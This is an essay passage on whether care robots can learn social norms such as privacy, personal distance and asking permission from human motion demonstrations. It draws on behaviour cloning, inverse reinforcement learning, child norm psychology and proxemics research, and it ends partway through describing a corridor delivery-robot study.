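# Can robots learn the social norms of care from motion demonstrations?

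## Care norms and the ways robots learn from human movement

A caregiver who washes a person in bed does much more than wash. They knock, say what is about to happen, and wait for an answer before touching anything. They stand close enough to reach the person's far arm but keep their face well back from the person's. They press the cloth just hard enough to clean, and slow down over a bruise. They uncover only one arm at a time, keep the curtain closed, and look away while the person washes between their own legs.

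Norms of distance, gentleness, deference (asking first, then acting on the answer) and privacy each apply to part of this scene. Caregivers learn such norms largely on the job, because hardly anyone has written them down in enough detail to work from. Engineers increasingly teach robots physical tasks by recording how people move. A robot trained on recordings of bed baths might learn the norms along with the washing, or it might learn only how to clean an arm.

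### What makes something a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid some action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (prevalence) and demand that one another follow it (normative demand). Covering the parts of a resident's body that are not being washed meets both conditions, because caregivers commonly do it and a colleague who found a resident uncovered would object. The definition does not require punishment, since a norm that nobody breaks never leads to any.

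Norms vary in how strongly they demand an action. Malle and colleagues write a norm as *D(A, C)*, a number attached to action *A* in context *C*, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Leaving the door open while a resident undresses might score close to 0, humming during the wash around 0.5, and asking before lifting a nightgown close to 1. Norms also depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named belonged to only one scene. If care norms are similarly specific, how close to stand during a bed bath is a poor guide to how close to sit during a meal.

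The demand condition separates norms from preferences and habits. Many people put milk in their coffee, to take the paper's example, but nobody requires others to do so, whereas people do expect each other to queue for the coffee. A caregiver who always starts with the left arm has a habit, even if every caregiver in the building does the same. Values are broader than norms. Dignity bears on almost everything in a nursing home, but "keep the sheet over her legs while you wash her back" applies to one situation.

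Safety limits also differ from norms, though the two are easy to confuse in robotics. A cap on contact force is based on what injures people, which would be the same in a community with no expectations about touch. A robot can stay under the cap and still handle someone roughly.

Many care norms are also tacit, meaning that people follow and enforce them but usually cannot state them in full. An experienced caregiver can tell a trainee to keep the resident covered, but will probably say "it depends" if asked how far the blanket may slip or how long to wait for an answer from someone with dementia. The caregiver will still notice at once when the trainee gets it wrong. The main reason to hope that robots can learn something from demonstrations is that people can follow these norms in practice without being able to describe them fully.

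Malle and colleagues hold that an agent properly follows a norm only if it knows that others follow and demand it, and acts for that reason. Norm adherence is a weaker notion that means acting as the norm requires, whatever the reason. It is the more useful standard for a robot arm that washes people.

### Four ways to record a demonstration

Engineers train robots on motion demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task or steering a robot through it. Different recording methods record different information, and no training method can recover a norm if the recording contains no trace of it.

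Motion capture uses cameras or body-worn sensors to record a person's movement as a moving skeleton. A robot cannot copy the skeleton directly because its proportions and joints differ from a human's. NVIDIA (2026) describes the usual solution, called retargeting, in which software scales the movement to the robot's size, solves for joint angles that put its limbs in the corresponding places, and corrects for joint limits and sliding feet. The output is a table giving the position and orientation of the robot's body and the angle of every joint in each frame. For a bed bath, such a table would show where the caregiver's hands went and when, but it would not record pressure, what the caregiver said, or the other person's facial expression.

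Video from the wearer's viewpoint does show the other person, and it is cheap to collect. *农民变身数据采集员* (滕, 2026) reports on villagers in a Shandong community who fold laundry and mop floors at home in ten-minute takes while a head-worn camera tracks their finger joints. Nearly 500 residents have trained for the work. A camera alone shows contact but not its force, so some collectors add sensor gloves. *Chinese robots learn their craft from human mentors* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a supermarket shelf-stocker whose equipment records touch and force as well as movement. Of all these set-ups, the camera and gloves together probably come closest to recording what a caregiver's hand does to someone's skin.

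In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while the robot's own sensors record the movement, so the data don't need to be translated from a human body. *Dual-arm Motion Generation for Repositioning Care based on Deep Predictive Learning* (2024) describes a humanoid robot that mirrors the arm movements of an operator in a motion-sensing suit. The robot slides one hand between the care recipient's neck and the bed, steadies the legs with the other, and lifts the upper body, while the system records camera images, joint angles and torques (the turning forces at the joints). Reaching behind the head without hitting it was hard to do remotely. The researchers made this easier by adjusting the arm's compliance (how far it gives way when pushed), so that it was soft for the reach and stiff for the lift. Part of the gentleness in the recordings therefore came from this setting rather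 than from the demonstrator.

The controls used to operate a robot can further limit what a demonstration captures. In *Close-Fitting Dressing Assistance Based on State Estimation of Feet and Garments* (2025), the operator used a game controller that moved the robot's two hands either in parallel or in opposite directions. Such a controller cannot convey how an experienced caregiver's fingers respond when a garment catches on a foot.

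The remaining method is to guide the robot's arm by hand while it records its joint angles. This gives accurate positions and needs no special equipment. The force readings are harder to interpret because they combine the teacher's grip with contact from whatever the arm is touching. Guiding the robot also takes the caregiver's hands off the person in the bed.

### From recordings to behaviour

Training turns recordings into a policy, the learned rule by which a robot picks its next action from what it senses. The most direct method is behaviour cloning. Engineers cut the demonstrations into *N* pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* (camera images, joint angles, perhaps forces) and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. They then adjust the policy's parameters θ until its output matches the demonstrator's action as closely as possible:

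$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_{\theta}(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here π is the policy and ℓ measures the mismatch, for example the squared difference between two sets of joint angles. The formula does not distinguish norms from habits. If the demonstrators always pause before touching a shoulder and always start on the left, the policy is rewarded equally for matching either. Small errors also accumulate. A hand that drifts a few centimetres off course puts the robot in a situation that no demonstrator was in, so the policy has no example to copy.

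*Scalable predictive processing framework for multitask caregiving robots* (Idei, Miyake and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest task to the bed bath in this line of research. The team steered a humanoid called Dry-AIREC through sitting a manikin up in bed and wiping its body with a towel, at three bed heights, and recorded each task nine times. In their method, which is related to behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to predict the next images, joint angles and torques in a recording. The network could perform both tasks and fill in parts of the manikin's body hidden by the robot's arms, though all the tests were in simulation. For norms, it is important that the recordings used a manikin, which weighed 8 kg and could not shiver, flinch or ask the operator to stop. They therefore contain no example of anyone responding to those things.

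Inverse reinforcement learning asks what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. It searches for a reward function *R*, a score for each action in each situation, under which the demonstrator's policy π_E does at least as well as any alternative π:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi_E\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

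The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest versions, *R* is a weighted sum of measurable features. For a bed bath, *R* might be the amount of skin cleaned, minus one weight times pressure, minus another weight times the amount of skin left uncovered. Caregivers who take extra seconds to refold a sheet would raise the weight on uncovered skin. The robot could then use that weight with a different body or bed, where a cloned movement might fail. This makes the method attractive for learning norms, although many reward functions can fit the same recordings. It also depends on someone having chosen to measure uncovered skin.

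Most work with actual patients is narrower than either method allows. *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025) describes a rehabilitation system that learns an exercise path and the forces along it from demonstration, then lets the patient move back and forth along it at their own pace. Letting the patient set the pace shows a small degree of deference, which came from the engineers' choice of a reversible path.

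### Care robots in late 2026

The care robots that attracted most attention in 2026 did not learn from demonstrations, and the big demonstration projects mostly record chores.

AIREC (AI-driven Robot for Embrace and Care) is a humanoid on a wheeled base. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, November 2026) reports that it was the first humanoid to transfer a medical manikin from bed to wheelchair without human intervention. The robot learned the lift through reinforcement learning in simulation, where the software tried out movements and kept those that scored well on a reward the designers wrote. The training used no caregiver's movements. Copying a person was hardly an option anyway, because when an expert operator tried the lift by remote control, the manikin slipped faster than the operator could react.

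The simulated runs show how much detail a hand-written reward needs. The comparison version scored the robot on bringing its hands to the body and the body to the wheelchair. The team trained that version five times in the harder of two scenarios. In one run the robot carried the simulated person upside down by the ankles, in two it threw the person into the air, in one it flipped the person through a full turn, and in one it succeeded. The designers' own version added terms that keep the robot's arms close to chosen points on the shoulders and thighs, withhold the transport reward if the arms drift away, and guide the body along a rough path. With these terms, the robot carried the person in much the same way in all five runs. The designers chose the contact points partly for comfort, so any consideration for the person in the lift comes from the designers.

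The physical demonstration was more limited than the simulation. AIREC replayed fixed trajectories at a third of the training frequency, without reacting to the manikin, and some replays failed. The manikin was 155 cm tall, weighed 15 kg and had its wrists and knees loosely wrapped together. Holding a 50 kg person at half a metre would take about 375 newton-metres from each shoulder motor, but AIREC's shoulder motors are rated at 220. Miller and colleagues also consider whole-body touch sensing essential for future versions.

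They also argue that human technique is a poor model for a robot, because caregivers lift the way they do to protect their backs. This seems right for the mechanics of lifting. The argument is weaker for norms, since a person in bed will presumably want some warning before being picked up, however strong the robot is.

Robots already working in homes do something much simpler. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, describes Robbie, a wheeled robot in the New Hampshire apartment of Brian Marquis, who has dementia, and his wife Brenda. Robbie is a Stretch 4, which sells for nearly $30,000. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and accepts either answer, reminds him about meals and medicine, and prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. It does all this by following a programmed protocol, which is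 posted on the couple's wall. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reports that the University of New Hampshire team behind Robbie was piloting such robots with five families. The team tailors the software to each household because, as its technical lead Momotaz Begum says, "Generalist AI is not ready yet". Robbie behaves considerately because someone asked the family what they wanted and programmed it to do that.

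Robot demonstrations are being collected in large numbers outside care. In Wuhan, 40 trainers operate robots to produce more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day in industrial, commercial, office, home and laboratory settings, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026) shows health care among the six sectors at a Beijing base, where a motion-capture hall is used to set benchmarks for how precise and smooth the robots' movements should be. But precision and smoothness are not care norms, and recordings of skilled care remain scarce. OpenRoboCare, which captures occupational therapists at work on manikins, is an exception. For now, developers in Japan are targeting peripheral care tasks. One of them told 서 (2026), in *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴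 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은[르포]* that their laundry-handling robot is meant for work that care staff need not do in person. The AIREC project aims to have robots do a more intimate task, changing nappies, by 2030, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026).

At an institute in Jiaxing, nearly 300 staff wear virtual-reality headsets and hold mechanical grippers to record demonstrations of tasks such as folding clothes and arranging flowers. In *【活力中国调研行】00后“数采员”* (宁, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a trainer there says that demonstrators have to limit the size of their movements and drop the small unconscious ones everybody makes. That is a sensible way to keep the data clean for folding a shirt, but in a bed bath some of those small movements may express tacit norms. For example, a hand that hovers for a moment before it touches may be how the caregiver asks permission.

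## What observed behaviour can show about a norm

A caregiver whose hand hovers before it touches may be asking permission. They may also be looking for the edge of a dressing, or remembering that their fingers are cold. A motion recording could look the same in each case. A general argument starts from ambiguities like this and concludes that movements cannot teach a norm by themselves:

1. A demonstration shows what a caregiver did in the situations that someone recorded.
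2. A norm covers more than that. It also fixes when the action is due, what would count as a breach and who may object.
3. Many different norms fit the same movements.
4. So the movements alone do not settle which norm the caregiver was following.

Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that one can make any course of action fit some rule. The argument is easy to overstate, because a learner usually has more evidence than the movements alone.

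### What a demonstration shows

Motion recordings contain slightly more evidence about norms than the argument implies. Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence for a norm: explicit instruction, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and other people's approval or disapproval. Recordings mostly show patterns of behaviour, but they can also show how much of a burden an action was for the person who did it.

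In the researchers' example, many people at an ice-cream stand on a hot day queue and eat ice cream, but only the queueing follows a norm. An observer has two clues. People queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways, and they queue even though they would rather order at once. Similarly, refolding a sheet after washing each limb takes a caregiver time and benefits someone else. If fifty caregivers all refold the sheet but differ in which arm they wash first, refolding is the better candidate for a norm.

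These clues can mislead. Malle and colleagues point out that people also walk upright very uniformly, because of their anatomy. Every caregiver on a ward might stand to the left of the bed because the right side is against a wall. And to see that a caregiver gave something up by acting, the learner has to know what else the caregiver could have done. According to the same paper, no algorithm in 2019 could use the benefits a person had passed up.

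Prohibitions are even harder to learn from demonstrations, because following one usually involves no visible action. *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* (Chernova and Thomaz, 2014) gives the example of a household where the red-handled knife must never go in the dishwasher because it will rust. A recording of someone loading that dishwasher would show, at most, a knife left on the counter. In fifty recordings of bed baths, nobody may photograph the resident or sing opera, but a robot could not tell from the recordings alone that only taking the photograph would break a norm.

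A cloned policy will probably do neither, since it reproduces its recordings. The gap matters more for a robot that plans its own movements to maximise a learned reward. Pulling the blanket off is the quickest way to reach both arms, and such a robot will do it unless the reward penalises it.

### How much of the norm a robot needs

Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, describe a toddler who moves a pawn one square forward. The move is legal in chess, but nobody would say the toddler is following the rules of chess. Research on animals raises the same doubt. One female chimpanzee who joined a new group gave up her own way of cracking nuts and adopted the group's way. She may have been conforming to a norm, or may just have found the new method more efficient.

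To adhere to a norm, a robot, like the toddler, only has to make the right moves. But the right move sometimes depends on who is entitled to object. A resident can perhaps give up her own claim to a drawn curtain, but not the claim of the woman in the next bed, who would rather not watch. Norms also depend on roles. Malle and colleagues note that a system using inverse reinforcement learning to infer norms from a classroom would classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking the norms the students follow. A robot trained on recordings of nurses has the opposite problem, because it would learn to lift blankets as nurses are allowed to, and residents may never have given a machine that permission.

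The robot also can't do without knowing when a norm applies, since it will work in rooms that nobody recorded.

### The curtain example

Suppose a caregiver follows one of two rules. Rule A is "close the curtain before every wash". Rule B is "close the curtain when others could see in, and otherwise leave it open". Suppose also that caregivers depart from their rule 5% of the time, because they forget or are in a hurry. Bayes' rule gives the effect of *n* independent recordings on the odds between the two:

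$$\frac{P(B\mid \text{recordings})}{P(A\mid \text{recordings})} \;=\; \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(\text{recording}_i \mid B)}{P(\text{recording}_i \mid A)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds before anyone looks at the recordings. Each recording then multiplies the odds by how much better rule B predicts it than rule A does.

| What the recording shows | Chance under rule A | Chance under rule B | Effect on the odds |
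|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ward, curtain closed | 95% | 95% | none |
| Shared ward, curtain open | 5% | 5% | none |
| Locked single room, curtain open | 5% | 95% | 19 to 1 towards B |
| Locked single room, curtain closed | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 towards A |

Each recording from a shared ward, where other patients can always see in, multiplies the odds by 1, so neither fifty nor five thousand of them would change the odds. One wash in a locked single room with the curtain open multiplies the odds in favour of rule B by 0.95/0.05, or 19. A learner who started undecided would then be 95% confident in rule B. One who started at 10 to 1 in favour of rule A would then favour rule B by 1.9 to 1, which is about 66% confidence.

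The factor of 19 depends on how reliable caregivers are. On a short-staffed ward where they depart from their rule 30% of the time, the same open curtain shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, because it could easily be a lapse. A learner therefore has to know how often caregivers lapse before it can tell what they were trying to do.

The wording of rule B matters too. It might require closing the curtain only when others could see in, and leave the caregiver free otherwise. If caregivers with that freedom close the curtain half the time out of habit, an open curtain in the locked room still favours B by 10 to 1 (0.5/0.05), but a closed one favours A by only 1.9 to 1 (0.95/0.5). Seeing someone omit an action is therefore good evidence that no norm required it, while seeing them do it is weak evidence that one did.

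Recording a single room still doesn't identify the rule, because rule C, "close the curtain on shared wards", fits all 51 recordings as well as rule B does. To tell the two rules apart, someone would have to record a shared ward with all the other beds empty, or a single room with the door open onto a busy corridor.

### Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Rules A and B illustrate a general result about inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, because no alternative scores higher. That reward fits every demonstration, so it contains no information about the demonstrator. Later methods exclude it by assuming, for example, that demonstrators choose higher-scoring actions more often.

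Less trivial rewards also agree. Take any reward *R* and any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, such as the share of the resident's body that the sheet covers. Then define a new reward:

$$R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The new reward seems to care about modesty, since it pays the robot for covering skin and charges it for uncovering skin. But when the extra terms are added up over time, with each step discounted by γ, every Φ after the first cancels:

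$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

What remains depends only on how the resident was lying at the start, so it changes every policy's score by the same amount. The same behaviour is therefore best under both *R* and *R'*, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Differences like the one between *R* and *R'* can easily mislead anyone who reads a learned reward to find out what the caregiver valued.

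This kind of ambiguity is harmless in practice, because the two rewards lead to the same actions in every room. The curtain example is more worrying. One reward might subtract a point for each moment of washing with the curtain open, while another subtracts it only if others could see in. On the shared ward, the two give identical scores at every moment of every recording. In a single room, where no one else could see in, only the first would penalise washing with the curtain open.

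The reward behind people's behaviour is even harder to identify without the assumption that they are nearly reliable. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given suitable assumptions about how the person falls short of it, and that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this. Motives are just as hard to recover. Malle and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning alone cannot tell an action that benefits the person doing it from one that benefits the community. For example, a caregiver may close the curtain for the resident's sake or to keep a supervisor from watching.

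### How children manage it

Small children seem to infer norms from observed behaviour without difficulty. In a study by Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler, Julia Heinz and Michael Tomasello (2016), three-year-olds happened to see an adult stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. Nobody taught the children anything, but as Schmidt and Rakoczy recount, they copied the action and then protested when someone else handled the junk differently. They did not protest if the adult had marked the action as an accident.

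In an earlier experiment, Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Tomasello found that three-year-olds can attribute a norm to a new action without teaching or words like "should" (*Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, 2011). The children in that study did, however, rely on the adult treating the action as something familiar.

The children inferred a norm about snail shells from a single action, but no such norm existed. Their quick inference therefore does not refute the argument from ambiguity.

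In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) give further reason to think that the norm comes from the child, because the children they studied had no adult behaviour to infer one from. They asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to come up with a way to play with a toy, then had a new puppet play with it the "wrong" way. Five-year-olds protested about as often when they had invented and played the game alone as when they had worked it out with others. Three-year-olds also protested, though less often.

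Adults have a milder form of the same tendency. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) reviews evidence that people of all ages conflate what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was not allowed. In another, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool, and their idea of its normal length blended the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths they had heard were good for hunting.

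Children's speed in learning norms seems to depend on a default assumption that whatever people do on purpose is how it ought to be done. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that this assumption helps children learn a huge number of conventions quickly. It probably works because most of what adults deliberately do around children follows some convention, and because other people correct children's mistakes.

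Behaviour cloning gives a robot much the same default as a three-year-old, since it copies habits along with norms. Copying a habit such as starting with the left arm is harmless. But operators who practise on a manikin have no reason to ask it for permission, so the robot would learn to treat washing people without asking as the norm.

Children also use more than the movement to infer a norm. In *Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Correct Non-Conforming Actions by Others* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2019), 60 infants in two groups watched an adult perform the same simple actions with equal confidence, such as using one block to push another across a board. For one group, she fetched a box of her games and announced that this was how the game went. For the other, she found an unfamiliar box, puzzled over its contents and seemed to make up the action. When a puppet later used the objects differently,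 infants in the game group corrected it more.

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) found something similar with older children and actions that served no purpose. The children usually copied the pointless steps whether the adult had presented the sequence as a method or as a way to reach a goal. Children who had learned it as a method protested more when a puppet left those steps out.

These two experiments support the sceptic's claim that different norms fit the same movements. Both groups of children saw the same actions, but they drew different conclusions because the adult had framed the actions differently. A motion-capture file would have been the same for both groups.

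### Showing and doing

People often move differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Mark Ho, Michael Littman and colleagues studied this in *Showing versus Doing: Teaching by Demonstration* (2016). Their participants moved towards a goal through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours lost them points and others were harmless. A person who only wants to reach the goal takes a short, safe route, from which an observer learns little about the colours it avoids. A person who is teaching can take a detour across several harmless colours to show that they are harmless. Participants changed their routes as the researchers' model of teaching predicted, and standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms learned more from those who were teaching than from those who were only trying to reach the goal.

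Learners also respond to the difference between a demonstration and an action someone does for their own purposes. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) tested 48 three-year-olds. For half, an adult called the child by name, said "Look!" and demonstrated an action with a new object. The others saw a stranger at a separate table do the same thing for her own purposes. Five puppets then came in one after another, and each used the object differently from the adult. Children in both groups protested at first, but those who had received a demonstration kept protesting for longer as evidence mounted that not everyone used the object the adult's way.

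For care robots, this is an encouraging reply to the argument from ambiguity, because a caregiver who understood the problem could choose demonstrations that avoid it. They might deliberately leave the curtain alone when washing someone in a locked single room, or look round at the other beds on a ward before reaching for it.

But the benefit depends on the training method. A system that infers goals can treat a detour as a message, while a cloned policy will copy it as a movement. Caregivers who know they are being filmed may also follow procedure strictly and close the curtain in every room, which removes the exceptions that would have distinguished one possible rule from another. And the Jiaxing rule against small unconscious movements would remove some of the glances and pauses that people use to show what matters.

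### Varied recordings and prior knowledge

Chernova and Thomaz assume that a teacher cannot demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation, so the examples have to be representative of the situations the robot will encounter. The curtain example suggests that, for norms, the most useful recordings are those in which the candidate rules require different behaviour, even if such cases are rare. A representative sample of washes from a hospital with mostly shared wards would include very few in single rooms. Someone has to think of the candidate rules before they can choose these recordings.

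Prior knowledge can also help narrow down which norms fit a demonstration. Suppose a recording shows a caregiver knock, then explain, then uncover an arm. Seven sets of ordering requirements fit that sequence, ranging from "any order will do" to "exactly this order". If the robot already knows that these steps always follow one fixed order, only one of the seven remains.

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, built a system that describes a task as a list of clauses of three types: things that must always hold, steps that must eventually happen, and steps that must come before others. It then calculates how probable each list is, given the demonstrations. The inferred lists were more than 90% similar to the true ones, both in an artificial domain and in the real task of setting a dinner table. The researchers observe that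 sensible restrictions on the possible orderings let the system learn from fewer demonstrations.

Their method also breaks ties like the one in the curtain example by favouring stricter rules. If a demonstration satisfies two lists and one has an extra clause, the odds shift 2 to 1 towards the longer list. Ten such demonstrations shift the odds by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one. The reasoning is that ten demonstrations would be unlikely to all satisfy an unnecessary clause by coincidence.

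That is sensible for laying a table, where an extra requirement does little harm. In a bed bath, "wash the left arm before the right" would also count as a clause, and demonstrations from ten caregivers trained by the same left-first instructor would make it look almost certain. One acceptable wash that started on the right would count heavily against the clause, but only if someone recorded it. The system can also learn from examples that someone has labelled unacceptable, which can supply the breaches that ordinary recordings lack.

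Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method requires people to choose the relevant facts beforehand. Shah and colleagues assume that the system already has a list of these facts and can tell from the data whether each is true. If "others could see in" is not on the list, the system cannot learn rule B from any number of demonstrations.

### Watching and being corrected

The argument from ambiguity seems too strong, because apprentices do learn norms that nobody can state. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of such tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that an art nobody can specify in detail can pass from master to apprentice only by example. The apprentice watches and imitates the master, and in doing so picks up rules that the master does not consciously know. If Polanyi is right,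 recordings of skilled caregivers are the natural way to teach a robot.

The sociologist Harry Collins is less hopeful. In the early 1970s he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none had succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had a working laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he distinguishes several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. People could state some of it but happen not to. Some is hard to state because it lies in how the body works, such as balancing on a bicycle, and Collins thinks machines can in principle acquire this. But cycling in traffic also requires knowing what drivers in that city expect and will tolerate, and Collins holds that people learn this only by living among them.

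A bed bath requires both physical skill and social judgement. Recordings with good force data could plausibly teach a robot to keep a steady hand on a wet shoulder, which is a physical skill like balancing on a bicycle. Knowing how long to wait for an answer from a particular resident on a particular ward is more like cycling in traffic, because it depends on understanding other people.

Polanyi's apprentice also differs from a robot that has only recordings, because the master is present. When a trainee leaves the blanket too low, the experienced caregiver who could only say "it depends" reaches over and pulls it up. The trainee's mistake creates a case that fifty correct washes would never contain, and by correcting it the caregiver shows a limit of the rule without being able to state the rule. Heyes adds that experts pass on norms without meaning to, through emotional reactions and casual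 remarks about what other people do.

So apprentices probably learn the usual pattern by watching and its limits by being corrected. But Malle and colleagues point out that people rarely praise anyone for merely keeping a norm, and that disapproval is least common in communities where nearly everyone behaves well. A robot watching staff in an excellent nursing home would therefore see the best examples but receive the fewest corrections.

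### Three questions to ask of any care norm

The argument from ambiguity holds for movements alone, but it is much stronger for some norms than for others. Three questions help show how far recordings can teach a particular norm.

1. Does the recording contain the fact that the norm depends on? For the curtain, that fact is whether anyone could see in. A wide camera view might capture it, while a table of joint angles would not. If the fact is missing, a robot can at best learn some substitute that happens to go with it, such as the type of room.

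2. Does that fact vary across the recordings? Fifty washes on a full ward contain it fifty times and still teach nothing about when the norm applies. The variation also has to be separate from other differences, or the robot cannot tell "others could see in" from "this is a shared ward".

3. Does a breach leave a trace? A resident may pull the sheet back up, turn away or complain, and a colleague may step in. Such reactions mark the limits of a norm even when the caregiver's movements do not. They appear only if someone sometimes gets it wrong, if the person in the bed is able to react, and if the equipment is recording that person as well as the caregiver.

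## Personal space

Distance should be the easiest care norm to learn from recordings, because any recording that locates two people also shows how far apart they are. Working out why they were that far apart is harder.

Personal space is the area around a person that others cannot enter without making that person uncomfortable. The anthropologist Edward Hall founded proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) he divided the space around a person into four zones.

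| Zone | Distance | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | up to about 45 cm | embracing, comforting, whispering |
| Personal | 45 cm to 1.2 m | talking with friends |
| Social | 1.2 to about 3.5 m | talking with strangers and in more formal settings |
| Public | beyond about 3.5 m | addressing an audience |

Hall based the zones on observations and interviews, and he expected them to vary between cultures and individuals. Roboticists often treat the boundaries as fixed and count how many times a robot comes within 45 cm or 1.2 m of a person.

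A bed bath takes place almost entirely in the intimate zone, often between people who met that morning. The norm is something like "come this close only for the washing, keep your face back, and move away when you have finished". A minimum distance couldn't express this, because the caregiver has to come close to do the job. More ordinary distances apply for the rest of the day, when someone brings tea or passes in the corridor.

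### How far apart people prefer to be

Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues made the largest comparison of these distances in *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017). They showed 8,943 people in 42 countries a drawing of two figures with a scale from 0 to 220 cm between them. Participants imagined being one of the figures and marked how close the other could come in a conversation without making them uncomfortable. On average, they wanted 135 cm from a stranger, 92 cm from an acquaintance and 32 cm from someone close to them.

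Sex and age made little difference. Women wanted nearly 4 cm more distance than men did from strangers and nearly 3 cm more from acquaintances. Each extra year of age added 0.08 cm to the distance people wanted from acquaintances and close people, so an 80-year-old would want about 4 cm more than a 30-year-old. Climate mattered more. The researchers estimated that people in a country 20°C warmer on average would stand 16 cm closer to strangers but 25 cm further from people they are close to.

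MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) reports that Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. This makes it hard to give a robot one distance setting per country. The Romanian sample was 56 people, 48 of them women, so the ranking may not be very reliable. Across the whole study, the distance people wanted from strangers correlated only weakly (0.38) with the distance they wanted from someone close. A caregiver is partly a stranger and partly someone close, and neither distance is much help in deciding where to stand while buttoning a resident's cardigan.

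The study also measured stated preferences, which Sorokowska and colleagues point out can differ from actual behaviour. They did not specify the sex of the approaching figure, and their scale stopped at 220 cm, so participants could not choose a larger distance. Preferences also change over time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the distances people wanted rose by about half worldwide, so a robot trained on recordings from 2021 might have learned a norm that no longer holds.

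### How close people let robots come

Experiments with robots have produced a much wider spread of distances. Michael Walters and colleagues found that about 40% of their participants were comfortable with a robot inside the intimate zone, possibly because they did not see it as a social being. Elena Torta and colleagues asked older people to stop an approaching small humanoid at a comfortable distance for interaction, and the participants stopped it 1.6 to 1.8 m away. The studies used different robots, people and tasks, so it is hard to tell which of these caused the difference.

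In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) ran a controlled experiment with 30 people to find what affects the distance they keep from a robot. Participants walked up to the robot, and it also approached them, sometimes driving itself and sometimes under remote control. People who had owned pets or worked with robots let it come closer. Those who scored high on neuroticism or already disliked robots kept it further away when it approached. When the robot's head pointed at their faces rather than their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. With only 30 participants, that last result could easily fail to replicate, but it suggests that the same approach path can be fine for one person and too close for another.

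It is difficult to pool the experiments into a single distance. To compile the data for their review and meta-analysis, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to estimate some of the information from figures in the original articles and obtain some by email. A later experiment, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues' *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, tested room size and mental workload because a literature review had found too little research on context. Designers of care robots would especially want to know about the effect of room size, because a nursing-home bedroom is small and full of furniture.

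There is also some reason to think that the closest distance is the wrong thing to copy. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot built for apartment corridors in Toyota's Woven City in Japan. Forty-two employees walked towards it in a mock corridor. In two conditions the robot respected Hall's boundary, either stopping or slowing down when it came within 1.2 m of the person. In the third it kept a constant speed and swerved only if it had to. In the fourth it moved from the middle of the corridor to the left, the customary side in Japan, when the person was 8 m away.

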